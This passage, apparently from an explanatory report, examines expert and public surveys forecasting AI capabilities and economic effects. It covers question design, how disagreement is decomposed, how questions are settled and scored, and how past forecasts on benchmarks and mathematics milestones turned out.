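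The uncertainty around these medians is large. Karger and colleagues also collected quantile forecasts (the 10% and 90% values) and, much as AI Impacts does, averaged the curves fitted to each person's answers. The economists' combined distribution for the rapid scenario gave about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050, compared with only one or two in a hundred in their overall forecasts.

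### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two people can disagree about future economic growth because one expects better AI, or because they disagree about what the same AI would do to the economy. We can't tell which from their overall forecasts. The table shows two invented versions of a disagreement between two respondents, Ana and Ben.

| | They disagree about pace | They disagree about effects |
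|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of rapid AI progress | 50% | 30% |
| Ben's chance of rapid AI progress | 10% | 30% |
| Growth Ana expects if progress is rapid | 6% | 9% |
| Growth Ben expects if progress is rapid | 6% | 3% |
| Growth both expect otherwise | 2% | 2% |
| Ana's overall forecast | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Ben's overall forecast | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The overall forecasts are almost the same in both versions. But if we tell Ana and Ben to assume rapid progress, their disagreement disappears in the version where they disagree about pace and grows to six points in the version where they disagree about effects.

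We can quantify this comparison with a *variance decomposition*, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. We give Ana's and Ben's forecasts equal weight, so the average chance of rapid progress is 30% in both versions. To keep the example simple, we assume both are certain about growth within each scenario.

When they disagree about pace, there is a 30% chance of 6% growth and a 70% chance of 2% growth. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 4² = 3.36, and all of it comes from uncertainty about which scenario will happen. When they disagree about effects, average growth in the rapid scenario is still 6%, so uncertainty about the scenario again contributes 3.36. Ana's and Ben's forecasts for the rapid scenario are each three points from that average, which adds 0.3 × 3² = 2.7. The total is 6.06, and about 45% of it comes from disagreement about effects.

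The 3.36 measures how unsure Ana and Ben are, taken together, about which scenario will happen. It is just as large when they agree completely about pace, so it doesn't measure disagreement about pace. Real respondents are also unsure about growth within a scenario, and that doubt has to be separated from disagreement between people.

After analysing the real forecasts this way, Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they hold different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they differ over how fast AI will progress. They also found much more disagreement within each group than between groups.

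A rough calculation supports the idea that disagreement about the pace of AI progress explains less of the difference in growth forecasts than disagreement about its economic effects. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of between 7% and 20%. The typical economist thought rapid progress would add a little over one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 7% to 20% would change an overall growth forecast by less than 0.2 points. When AI experts and economists both assumed rapid progress, their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s differed by 1.8 points.

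Much of the remaining spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. For 2025 to 2029, the typical economist gave growth under rapid progress an 80% chance of falling between 1.2% and 5.5%. The corresponding range for all the economists combined was only a little wider, at 1.2% to 6.4%. Many economists are evidently very unsure what highly capable AI would do, rather than split into two confident camps.

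Karger and colleagues summarise Cunningham (2025) as taking the opposite view, that forecasters largely agree about the economics and disagree mainly about whether transformative AI will arrive. Published work gives this view some support. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that realistic near-term adoption of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Trammell and Korinek review models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern very different levels of capability.

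Both views could also be right about different groups of people. For example, AI company staff might forecast more unemployment than the public in a survey, while the relationship between expected AI capability and expected unemployment is the same in both groups. The difference between the groups' average forecasts could then come entirely from different expectations about capability, as Cunningham's argument implies.

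But two groups can have the same relationship on average while the individuals in each group disagree widely. Suppose the correlation between expected capability and expected unemployment were 0.5. Beliefs about capability would account for only 25% of the variation in unemployment forecasts (the square of the correlation). The rest would come from other factors, including different views about the economy. So Cunningham could be right about why AI company staff and the public differ, while Karger and colleagues could be right about why economists differ from one another.

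A more serious problem with comparing pace and effects in this way is that the scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030, but many of the forecasts are for 2050. Suppose two economists agree that participation will be 50% once AI can do nearly all work and 60% until then. Both are told to assume slow progress to 2030. One expects AI to be able to do nearly all work by 2040, and the other doesn't expect this before 2060. Their forecasts for 2050 will differ by ten points. A decomposition based on the 2030 scenarios would count this as disagreement about effects, even though the economists disagree only about pace.

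It is hard to say how much this matters in the real data. It should matter less in the rapid scenario, where AI is better than people at most tasks by 2030, and for economic forecasts for 2030. Researchers could test this by also describing AI's capabilities in 2050 and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks.

### What conditional answers leave open

Most of the conditional forecasts will never be tested, because at most one of the three scenarios will be judged the best match in 2030. By the economists' own probabilities, their forecasts for rapid progress have an 86% chance of going untested. Those forecasts are arguably the most important for governments to get right, because preparing for rapid progress might take years.

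Even the scenario that comes true would test the forecasts only once. If growth turned out to be 3.5% after rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast would look right, but so might a forecast that AI would add three percentage points to growth and a trade war would subtract two.

Respondents may also imagine the same scenario differently. Each scenario combines advances in research, office work, creative work and robotics, which could progress at different speeds. The researchers told respondents to choose the best overall match, so someone could choose the rapid scenario while expecting robots to remain clumsy. That person would probably forecast many more jobs in 2050 than someone who took the description of robots literally, and their different assumptions about robots would look like a disagreement about the economy.

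The difference between forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress may reflect things other than the effect of AI. Suppose a deep recession would make companies cut their spending on AI. A respondent who assumes rapid progress should then think a recession less likely, and so forecast higher growth even if AI itself adds nothing. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that worlds with rapid progress would differ in other ways, and caution against treating the difference as a cleanly identified effect of AI.

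Researchers can catch some inconsistencies. A respondent's scenario probabilities have to add up to 100%, and the overall average should equal the average of the conditional forecasts weighted by those probabilities. Someone who expects 2% growth with slow progress, 3% with moderate progress and 4% with rapid progress can't consistently expect 5% overall. Karger and colleagues ran checks of this kind and invited people to revise answers that failed, which made little difference to the group results. Answers that pass every check can still be wrong about the economics.

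We also can't infer from a forecast of growth under rapid progress how much the respondent expects people to use AI. One economist might forecast 3% growth because she thinks few firms will adopt AI, and another because he thinks nearly all firms will adopt it but gain little. A government that wanted faster growth would have reason to remove obstacles to adoption only if the first economist were right. Researchers could distinguish the two views by also asking, for each scenario, what share of work hours people will spend using AI.

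## How answers are collected, settled and scored

In 2023, AI researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) either 17 or 34 years away, depending on how the form asked for their answer, even though it defined the milestone the same way in both cases. Survey organizers also choose how to combine the answers and how to decide later who was right, and these choices affect forecasts of adoption as much as forecasts of capability.

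### A probability for each year, or a year for each probability

A *fixed-year* question names a year and asks for a probability, such as "How likely is it by 2040?" A *fixed-probability* question names a probability and asks for a year, such as "By what year is it 50% likely?" In principle the format shouldn't matter, because someone who sees an even chance by 2040 should answer "50%" to the first question and "2040" to the second.

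Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of the two formats for the whole survey. Half estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half usually gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the longest period was 40 years, because of a mistake in an earlier round that AI Impacts has kept for consistency.

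The fixed-year group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 34 years, and the fixed-probability group within 17. Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in previous rounds. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight when they average the respondents' curves. The combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years, which gives the headline date of 2047. The date would have been 2057 using only the fixed-year questions and 2040 using only the fixed-probability questions.

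The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is smaller than the gap between formats, but the format did not cause it, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. Even the fixed-year group's wait of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. Changes from one round to the next are therefore better evidence than any single date.

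The years printed on the form may influence respondents' answers. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may spread her probabilities over that range and leave some for later, whereas someone who has to supply the years has no range to follow. AI Impacts could test this by replacing 40 years with 100 for some respondents and checking whether their answers for 10 and 20 years change.

Each format also has awkward cases. A person who doubts a milestone will ever arrive has no year to write for "90% likely". Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Another 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time. The chance that something has happened by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later, so the researchers removed those answers.

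A fixed-probability question is a quantile question in which the unknown quantity is a date. For adoption, LEAP usually fixes the year and asks for quantiles of the amount, such as the share of work hours. It could instead ask how likely the share is to exceed 20%, but respondents might take the 20% as a hint. Quantile questions still give some hint, because respondents see the current figure before they answer.

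Question format can matter most for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's wording, and were much lower when the form gave the odds of other rare events as examples.

### How LEAP collects its forecasts

LEAP is meant to represent the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues searched for highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, people who helped build leading models, and research staff at AI policy institutes. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let invitees recommend others. Their main lists had about 4,000 names. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by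 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies.

The experts who answered differed from those invited. In the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of the original lists. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of the original lists. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by *raking*, a common method in opinion polling that adjusts each person's weight until the sample matches its target on several characteristics at once. Employees of top labs therefore count about twice as much as they otherwise would.

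The weights barely changed the results, which is somewhat reassuring, but weights can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, if the lab employees who expect the fastest progress are too busy to fill in surveys, counting their colleagues' answers twice won't recover the missing views.

Each wave has five or six questions, which come with background information and a recent figure where one exists. For an uncertain quantity, respondents type their 25%, 50% and 75% values or drag points on a chart, then explain their reasoning in writing. Experts' explanations average 92 words. They can reveal misreadings that the numbers alone might not show, such as those of the question about AI in classrooms.

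Superforecasters earn about half as much per survey as experts (about $83 versus $167) but spend about twice as long on it (a median of 90 minutes versus 44). Several panellists decline to answer certain questions because they have inside information. They are right to decline, but forecasts about a company's next model may therefore leave out the people who know most about it.

AI Impacts draws a new sample of recently published researchers each time, so part of any change between rounds could come from a change in who answered. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which shows whether individuals have changed their minds, but some drop out. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% after that. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute for the first time repeated a question from the first wave, which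 asked about AI's impact on society by 2040.

Murphy and colleagues normally combine answers by taking the median. They use the average when a respondent's answers have to add up to 100%, because the medians might not. For example, if three people give slow, moderate and rapid progress 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 30/20/50, the medians are 30, 30 and 20, which add up to 80.

### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

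Murphy and colleagues also fit a curve to each expert's answers and average the curves into a *pooled distribution*, as AI Impacts does, but they apply the survey weights. The result is the same as repeatedly picking an expert at random and drawing one outcome from that expert's curve.

For the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the middle half of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts runs from 9% to 30%. The middle half of the pooled distribution is wider, from 7.3% to 34.6%, because it also includes each expert's uncertainty about their own answer.

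A variance decomposition, like the one for the growth forecasts, can separate the two sources of spread. The pooled variance equals the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their means. If one expert's curve has a mean of 10% and another's has a mean of 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average individual variance is 5² = 25. Each mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 15%, so the variance of the means is also 25. Half of the total variance of 50 comes from the experts' own uncertainty, and half from disagreement between them.

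Across all the LEAP questions that let respondents express uncertainty, 49% of the variance comes from uncertainty within experts and 51% from disagreement between them. So if discussion brought all the experts to the same central forecast without making them more certain, about half of the variance would remain.

The shares of variance that come from each expert's own uncertainty and from disagreement between experts vary with the question and the date. For work hours, uncertainty within experts accounts for 65% of the variance in the 2025 forecasts and 53% in the 2030 forecasts. Both uncertainty and disagreement grow over that time, but disagreement grows faster.

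These percentages are approximate because respondents give no values below their 25% point or above their 75% point. Half of each person's probability lies in those regions, where the researchers have to assume the curve's shape. Variance is especially sensitive to the extreme values there. Murphy and colleagues also caution that a pooled distribution is not necessarily the most accurate forecast, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts can produce a poorly calibrated one.

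### What counts as the answer

Some LEAP questions have an official source. For the number of jobs in a group of occupations, the organizers will use employment data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or the closest broader category if the bureau has no figure for one of the occupations. Few questions can be settled with less ambiguity, but official surveys can change too, as the Census Bureau's AI question did.

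A benchmark question needs more rules, even though it looks equally objective. LEAP asks for the highest score that any AI will reach on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. If Epoch revises the problems, the organizers promise to seek a test on the April 2025 version. They will consult outside experts if there are no usable reports, for example because Epoch stopped reporting scores once models solved nearly all the problems, and will adjust or throw out a score that depends on a model having trained on the problems.

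Other outcomes require judgement. One LEAP question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, one of which people had solved by July 2025. If mathematicians report that AI helped, a panel of five specialists will vote on whether its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. The answer also depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, so a correct proof could count as "no" if it appeared too late for the institute to confirm it.

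Where there is no outside source, the organizers can ask the panellists on the settlement date to estimate the true value. They can also ask in advance what share of the panel will hold some opinion, such as what percentage of panellists will say in 2030 that unreliability has significantly slowed AI adoption. Such a question has a definite answer, but the answer is about experts' opinions and can depend on who is on the panel. One 2030 question described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists. Among the experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, the shares were 22% and 20%. The organizers have promised to recruit a panel with the original mix if the membership changes significantly.

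Some questions will never be settled. One asks respondents to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, from windshield wipers to the rise of humans, and the organizers consider it too subjective to settle. This is also the question they repeated in 2026, which can show how opinions are changing but not whether they are becoming more accurate.

### The dispute over the 23%

LEAP's survey asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario of AI progress as the best match in December 2030. When LEAP's first paper came out in November 2025, it reported the answers as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario can differ from the scenario's probability, just as a politician who expects 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of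 winning.

The pseudonymous forum writer titotal gives the fullest version of the objection in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*. In a slightly simplified version of the argument, a respondent believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise, since experts can disagree about what has happened. The share she expects on average is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. But if she wants to be as close as possible most of the time, her best guess is 20%.

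So 23%, 35% and 20% could all describe the same beliefs. LEAP scores such answers by squared error, which makes 35% her best answer. Her best answer would be 23% if she expected every panellist to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and none to choose it otherwise, but few people would expect that.

Probably few respondents did this calculation. The scenarios took up more than two pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted he had misread the question. If the organizers themselves described the answers as probabilities, some respondents probably gave probabilities.

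The institute changed its wording, and the paper now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended asking what the panel will choose, saying that they need a question they can score and that people might disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true. They also argued that a respondent who will call progress rapid no matter what happens can still usefully predict what other experts will conclude.

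This is a good reason to include questions about the panel, but not to rely on them alone. As titotal points out, a respondent who is sure that the panel will judge correctly could give the same answer as one who thinks panellists choose at random. The proposed solution is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then add questions about the panel that can be scored. Karger and colleagues' scenario study used an intermediate version that asked for the probability that a panel would choose each scenario.

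Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with spotting the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted a reliable general household robot for mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario were supposed to choose it as the closest match, so a vote for "slow" could mean anything from steady improvement to no improvement.

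The new wording can't show which question people thought they were answering, so the 23% is best treated as a rough sign that most experts doubted rapid progress. The question was one of 18, and the researchers maintain that the error did not greatly affect the paper's main findings. titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest.

### How scoring rewards honest answers

LEAP scores forecasts of yes-or-no events with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

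The squaring gives people a reason to be honest. If someone believes the probability is *q* but writes *p*, her expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when she writes what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*.

For quantities, LEAP uses *quantile loss*, which can penalize high and low guesses at different rates. If the outcome is below a person's 25% value, each point of error adds 0.75 to the loss. If it is above, each point adds 0.25. The rates are equal for the 50% value and reversed for the 75% value. Raising the 25% value slightly can therefore increase the loss by three times as much as it can reduce it, so a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by choosing the value that she thinks the outcome has a one in four chance of falling below.

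The table compares two invented forecasts of the driverless share of ride-hailing trips. The loss is the sum for all three values.

| Forecast (25%, 50%, 75% values) | Loss if the share is 4% | Loss if the share is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 2%, 5%, 12% | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| Confident: 3%, 4%, 5% | 0.5 | 16.0 |

The confident forecaster does better when she is right and worse when she is wrong, which is what we would want.

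LEAP pays prizes based on these scores after adjusting for the questions' difficulty and units. Murphy and colleagues note that prizes can spoil the incentive to be honest if most of the money goes to the top few people. A respondent may then be more likely to win with an extreme forecast that is probably wrong than with a sensible one that many others share.

### Ten intervals are not many

People often check quantile forecasts by *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall within the stated range. The range from the 25% value to the 75% value should contain the outcome half the time. If a forecaster's ranges contain only three of ten outcomes, she may seem overconfident.

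But a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get this result. Ten independent questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of hits and misses. One pattern has no hits, 10 have one, 45 have two and 120 have three, so 176 patterns, or 17%, have three hits or fewer. If the same 30% hit rate continued for 40 independent questions, the probability of a hit rate that low would be less than 1%, and we would have good reason to doubt her calibration.

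AI forecasts usually aren't independent. A burst of technical progress could raise test scores, revenue and electricity use together, and push all of them above people's ranges. Suppose the ten questions form two independent groups of five, and all the questions in a group hit or miss together. Each group still has a 50% chance of hitting. The chance of three hits or fewer is then 25%, because it requires both groups to miss. That would mean no hits at all, which would have only about a 0.1% chance if all ten questions were independent.

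Adding respondents doesn't solve this problem, because if 300 experts all miss the same figure for AI investment, their misses count as one failed test rather than 300.

Useless forecasts can also score well on coverage. A forecaster could get exactly 50% coverage by making half of her ranges so wide that they always contain the outcome and the other half so narrow that they never do. Quantile loss penalizes both kinds of range, so it makes sense to report it alongside coverage.

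### Who should answer which question

Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its economic effects. This division seems sensible, because each group answers the questions closest to its own research. LEAP asks both groups the same questions, and we might expect their answers to differ considerably.

Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. Most of the disagreement is between people in the same field. Sarma and colleagues similarly observed that even co-workers who share a background and see the same evidence often disagree sharply about AI timelines and risks.

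Expertise may still matter. Each group had only about 70 to 120 people with widely varying opinions, so modest differences between groups would be hard to detect. LEAP also recruited many of its economists because they publish on AI or attend conferences about it, so these economists may have more in common with AI researchers than with other economists.

The gap between experts and the public is clearer. The median expert expects AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expects 50%. Experts also gave AI a 32% chance of mattering at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution by 2040, compared with the public's 22%. The two groups' forecasts still overlap a great deal. If we picked one person from each group at random, the expert would expect faster progress roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't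 differ.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the LEAP forecasts of some members of the public with the same people's accuracy scores from earlier studies. The relationship was weak on every question, and its direction varied. Less accurate people expected more driverless trips and more AI-discovered drugs than more accurate people did, but less investment and less use of AI companions.

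Superforecasters gave answers close to the experts' on most questions but predicted slightly less progress overall. They are a natural choice for questions that depend on many factors, such as how regulation, prices and habits will together affect adoption. AI researchers are a better choice for narrow technical questions, where a generalist may not know which obstacles are serious. When a question needs both kinds of knowledge, an organizer can ask researchers to forecast the capability and then ask economists or superforecasters what would follow from it.

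LEAP's experts don't include a separate group of buyers, the people who decide whether a hospital or an insurance company will pay for AI. Its industry group comes from companies that develop AI, and they may know more about what a product can do than about why a customer would refuse it. A purchasing manager knows her budget, her existing contracts and how much checking her firm requires, so she is well placed to forecast her firm's use of AI over the next year. A survey could combine many such forecasts. She has much less of an advantage in forecasting ten years ahead, because she doesn't know what will be on sale.

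## How forecasts of capability have turned out

Most expert forecasts about AI are for years that haven't arrived yet, but enough deadlines have passed for a first check. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, especially in mathematics. But AI researchers in 2016 got the overall pace roughly right, and AI enthusiasts in one survey predicted two of the test scores for 2025 almost exactly.

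### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute released the scores in September 2025, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them.

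Three of the settled questions were about how well AI would score on benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems for school pupils, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, and QuALITY has questions about long passages. A fourth question was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to each actual outcome.

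| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who makes many forecasts will sometimes give a 10% chance to something that happens, so one low forecast is weak evidence of poor forecasting. How strong the evidence from four is depends on whether the outcomes were connected. If they were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The experts' probabilities would give about 1 in 500, which is 65 times as high. But one advance in language models could raise all four results together. In the most extreme case, where Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would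 equal the chance of the gold. The experts' probability would then be less than four times the superforecasters', which would still be only 1 in 43.

These forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected cheaper hydrogen from renewable electricity and far more carbon dioxide captured from the air. The median superforecaster predicted that the hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This makes it harder to attribute the AI experts' better forecasts to greater knowledge of AI, since they may just have shared a general optimism among specialists that happened to suit their field.

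Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such algorithms. Assuming no change would have been a poor way to forecast AI scores, however. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

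Forecasts of the Olympiad result moved much closer as the contest approached. In early 2025, 15 people had answered the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, and their median date was November 2025. This question was stricter than the tournament's because it required a publicly available model.

### The 2016 milestones

Researchers who answered the first AI Impacts survey had more success. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts for 32 narrow tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. For each task, respondents had estimated how many years it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A laboratory may still need a year to get a feasible task working, so Levermore scored only the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

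By his estimate, the respondents expected AI to manage about nine of the tasks by then, and it had managed ten. For eight tasks, the respondents' median was five and a half years or less, and AI had done exactly half of them:

- AI could win at poker, sort very long lists, group pictures of unfamiliar objects, and answer factual questions better than experts.
- It couldn't yet beat the best people at StarCraft or Angry Birds, learn Atari games from 20 minutes of play, or fold laundry as well as a person.

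The other six successes, which included writing good Python code, transcribing speech and making a video from a photograph, all came early. Respondents had expected each to take ten years. Levermore concludes that AI progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if respondents had put every task 1.5 times further in the future, and to 0.29 if 1.5 times closer. This is good evidence that they had the overall pace about right.

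It is less clear whether respondents knew which tasks would come first. Levermore tested this by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, which worsened the score to 0.31. But he did this only once, and the result was worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27 using the numbers in his table. Respondents did know something about the order, but this improved their score very little. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22.

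These results depend on Levermore's judgement of what AI could do. He relied on public evidence, so he may have missed capabilities that laboratories had not disclosed. Some of his decisions are also debatable. For example, he judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks, although ChatGPT had been out for more than two months. His 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15. If the true number was 15, the respondents had expected far too few.

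The date of scoring also matters, because language models were improving so quickly. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* argues that respondents in the 2022 survey did much worse. The reader says they put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had clearly reached already. The reader suspects that the 2016 respondents were just lucky. This is one person's impression rather than a scoring of all the tasks, but a check of the 2016 forecasts a year or two later could well have found more milestones reached earlier than forecast.

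### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls this one of the worst misses.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof by one of the company's unreleased AI systems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. According to the proof, it can. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of the system worked together on the proof and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

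OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and it passed that check. This makes a hidden gap in the reasoning much less likely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the problem the prize asks about. IBTimes Australia reported in September that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof, and Todd wrote in late October that formal validation could take several years.

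Official recognition will be slow even if the solution is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. Journalists differ on whether to call the problem solved. Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), while Science News ran *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

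Whether AI has reached the AI Impacts milestone may not depend on this proof alone, because "an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem" could include other famous problems. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in May that its model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October, though that count also comes from OpenAI. It would be surprising if all of these results were wrong. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, AI reached the milestone about 28 years before the median date and less than two years after the survey.

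A median that is 28 years off isn't enough to judge how surprised the respondents should be, because it leaves out the chance they gave to an early solution. Two respondents could both give a 50% chance of a solution by 2054, while one gives a 15% chance by 2027 and the other considers a solution by then impossible. The first would have been much less wrong.

On LEAP's version of the question, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more, according to Sarma and colleagues. If the proof holds, 60% will look like a reasonable forecast, but few of those experts can have expected a solution within about a year. If an expert assumed the same chance each year until someone succeeded, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would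 imply about 6% a year and only a 7% chance by September 2026.

Todd had forecast a 7% chance by December 2027, which he calls badly wrong. In June 2026, the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question about the Millennium problems, gave a median date of December 2035 and about a one in four chance before 2030. OpenAI announced its proof less than three months later. However, the Metaculus forecasters were predicting something that would take longer, since their question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and no human help.

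### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Questions about benchmark scores are easier to settle, and the best results so far come from the AI Digest survey for 2025. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the 421 respondents mostly found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas AI Impacts respondents from the same period expected it in 2042.

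Survey respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the code supplied at the start gets 0 and a standard set by human experts gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real faults in Python software, Cybench uses problems from professional cybersecurity contests, and OSWorld tests simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath is the set of hard mathematics problems that LEAP also uses. The table shows the AI Digest results beside LEAP's.

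| Benchmark | Who forecast it, and when | Deadline | Median forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI Digest, around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | AI Digest, around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | AI Digest, around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | AI Digest, around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
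| SWE-bench Verified | AI Digest, around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts, 2025 | End of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | LEAP experts, November to December 2025 | End of 2026 | 14% | 33% or 53%, soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

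The AI Digest respondents' forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high. Some reasoned that scores usually climb quickly to the top of a benchmark once they start rising. But at the time of Epoch AI's analysis, the models it had run had solved only 87% of the problems between them, slightly less than the median forecast for a single model.

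The close results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better. The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The two errors mostly cancelled out when Epoch AI combined them.

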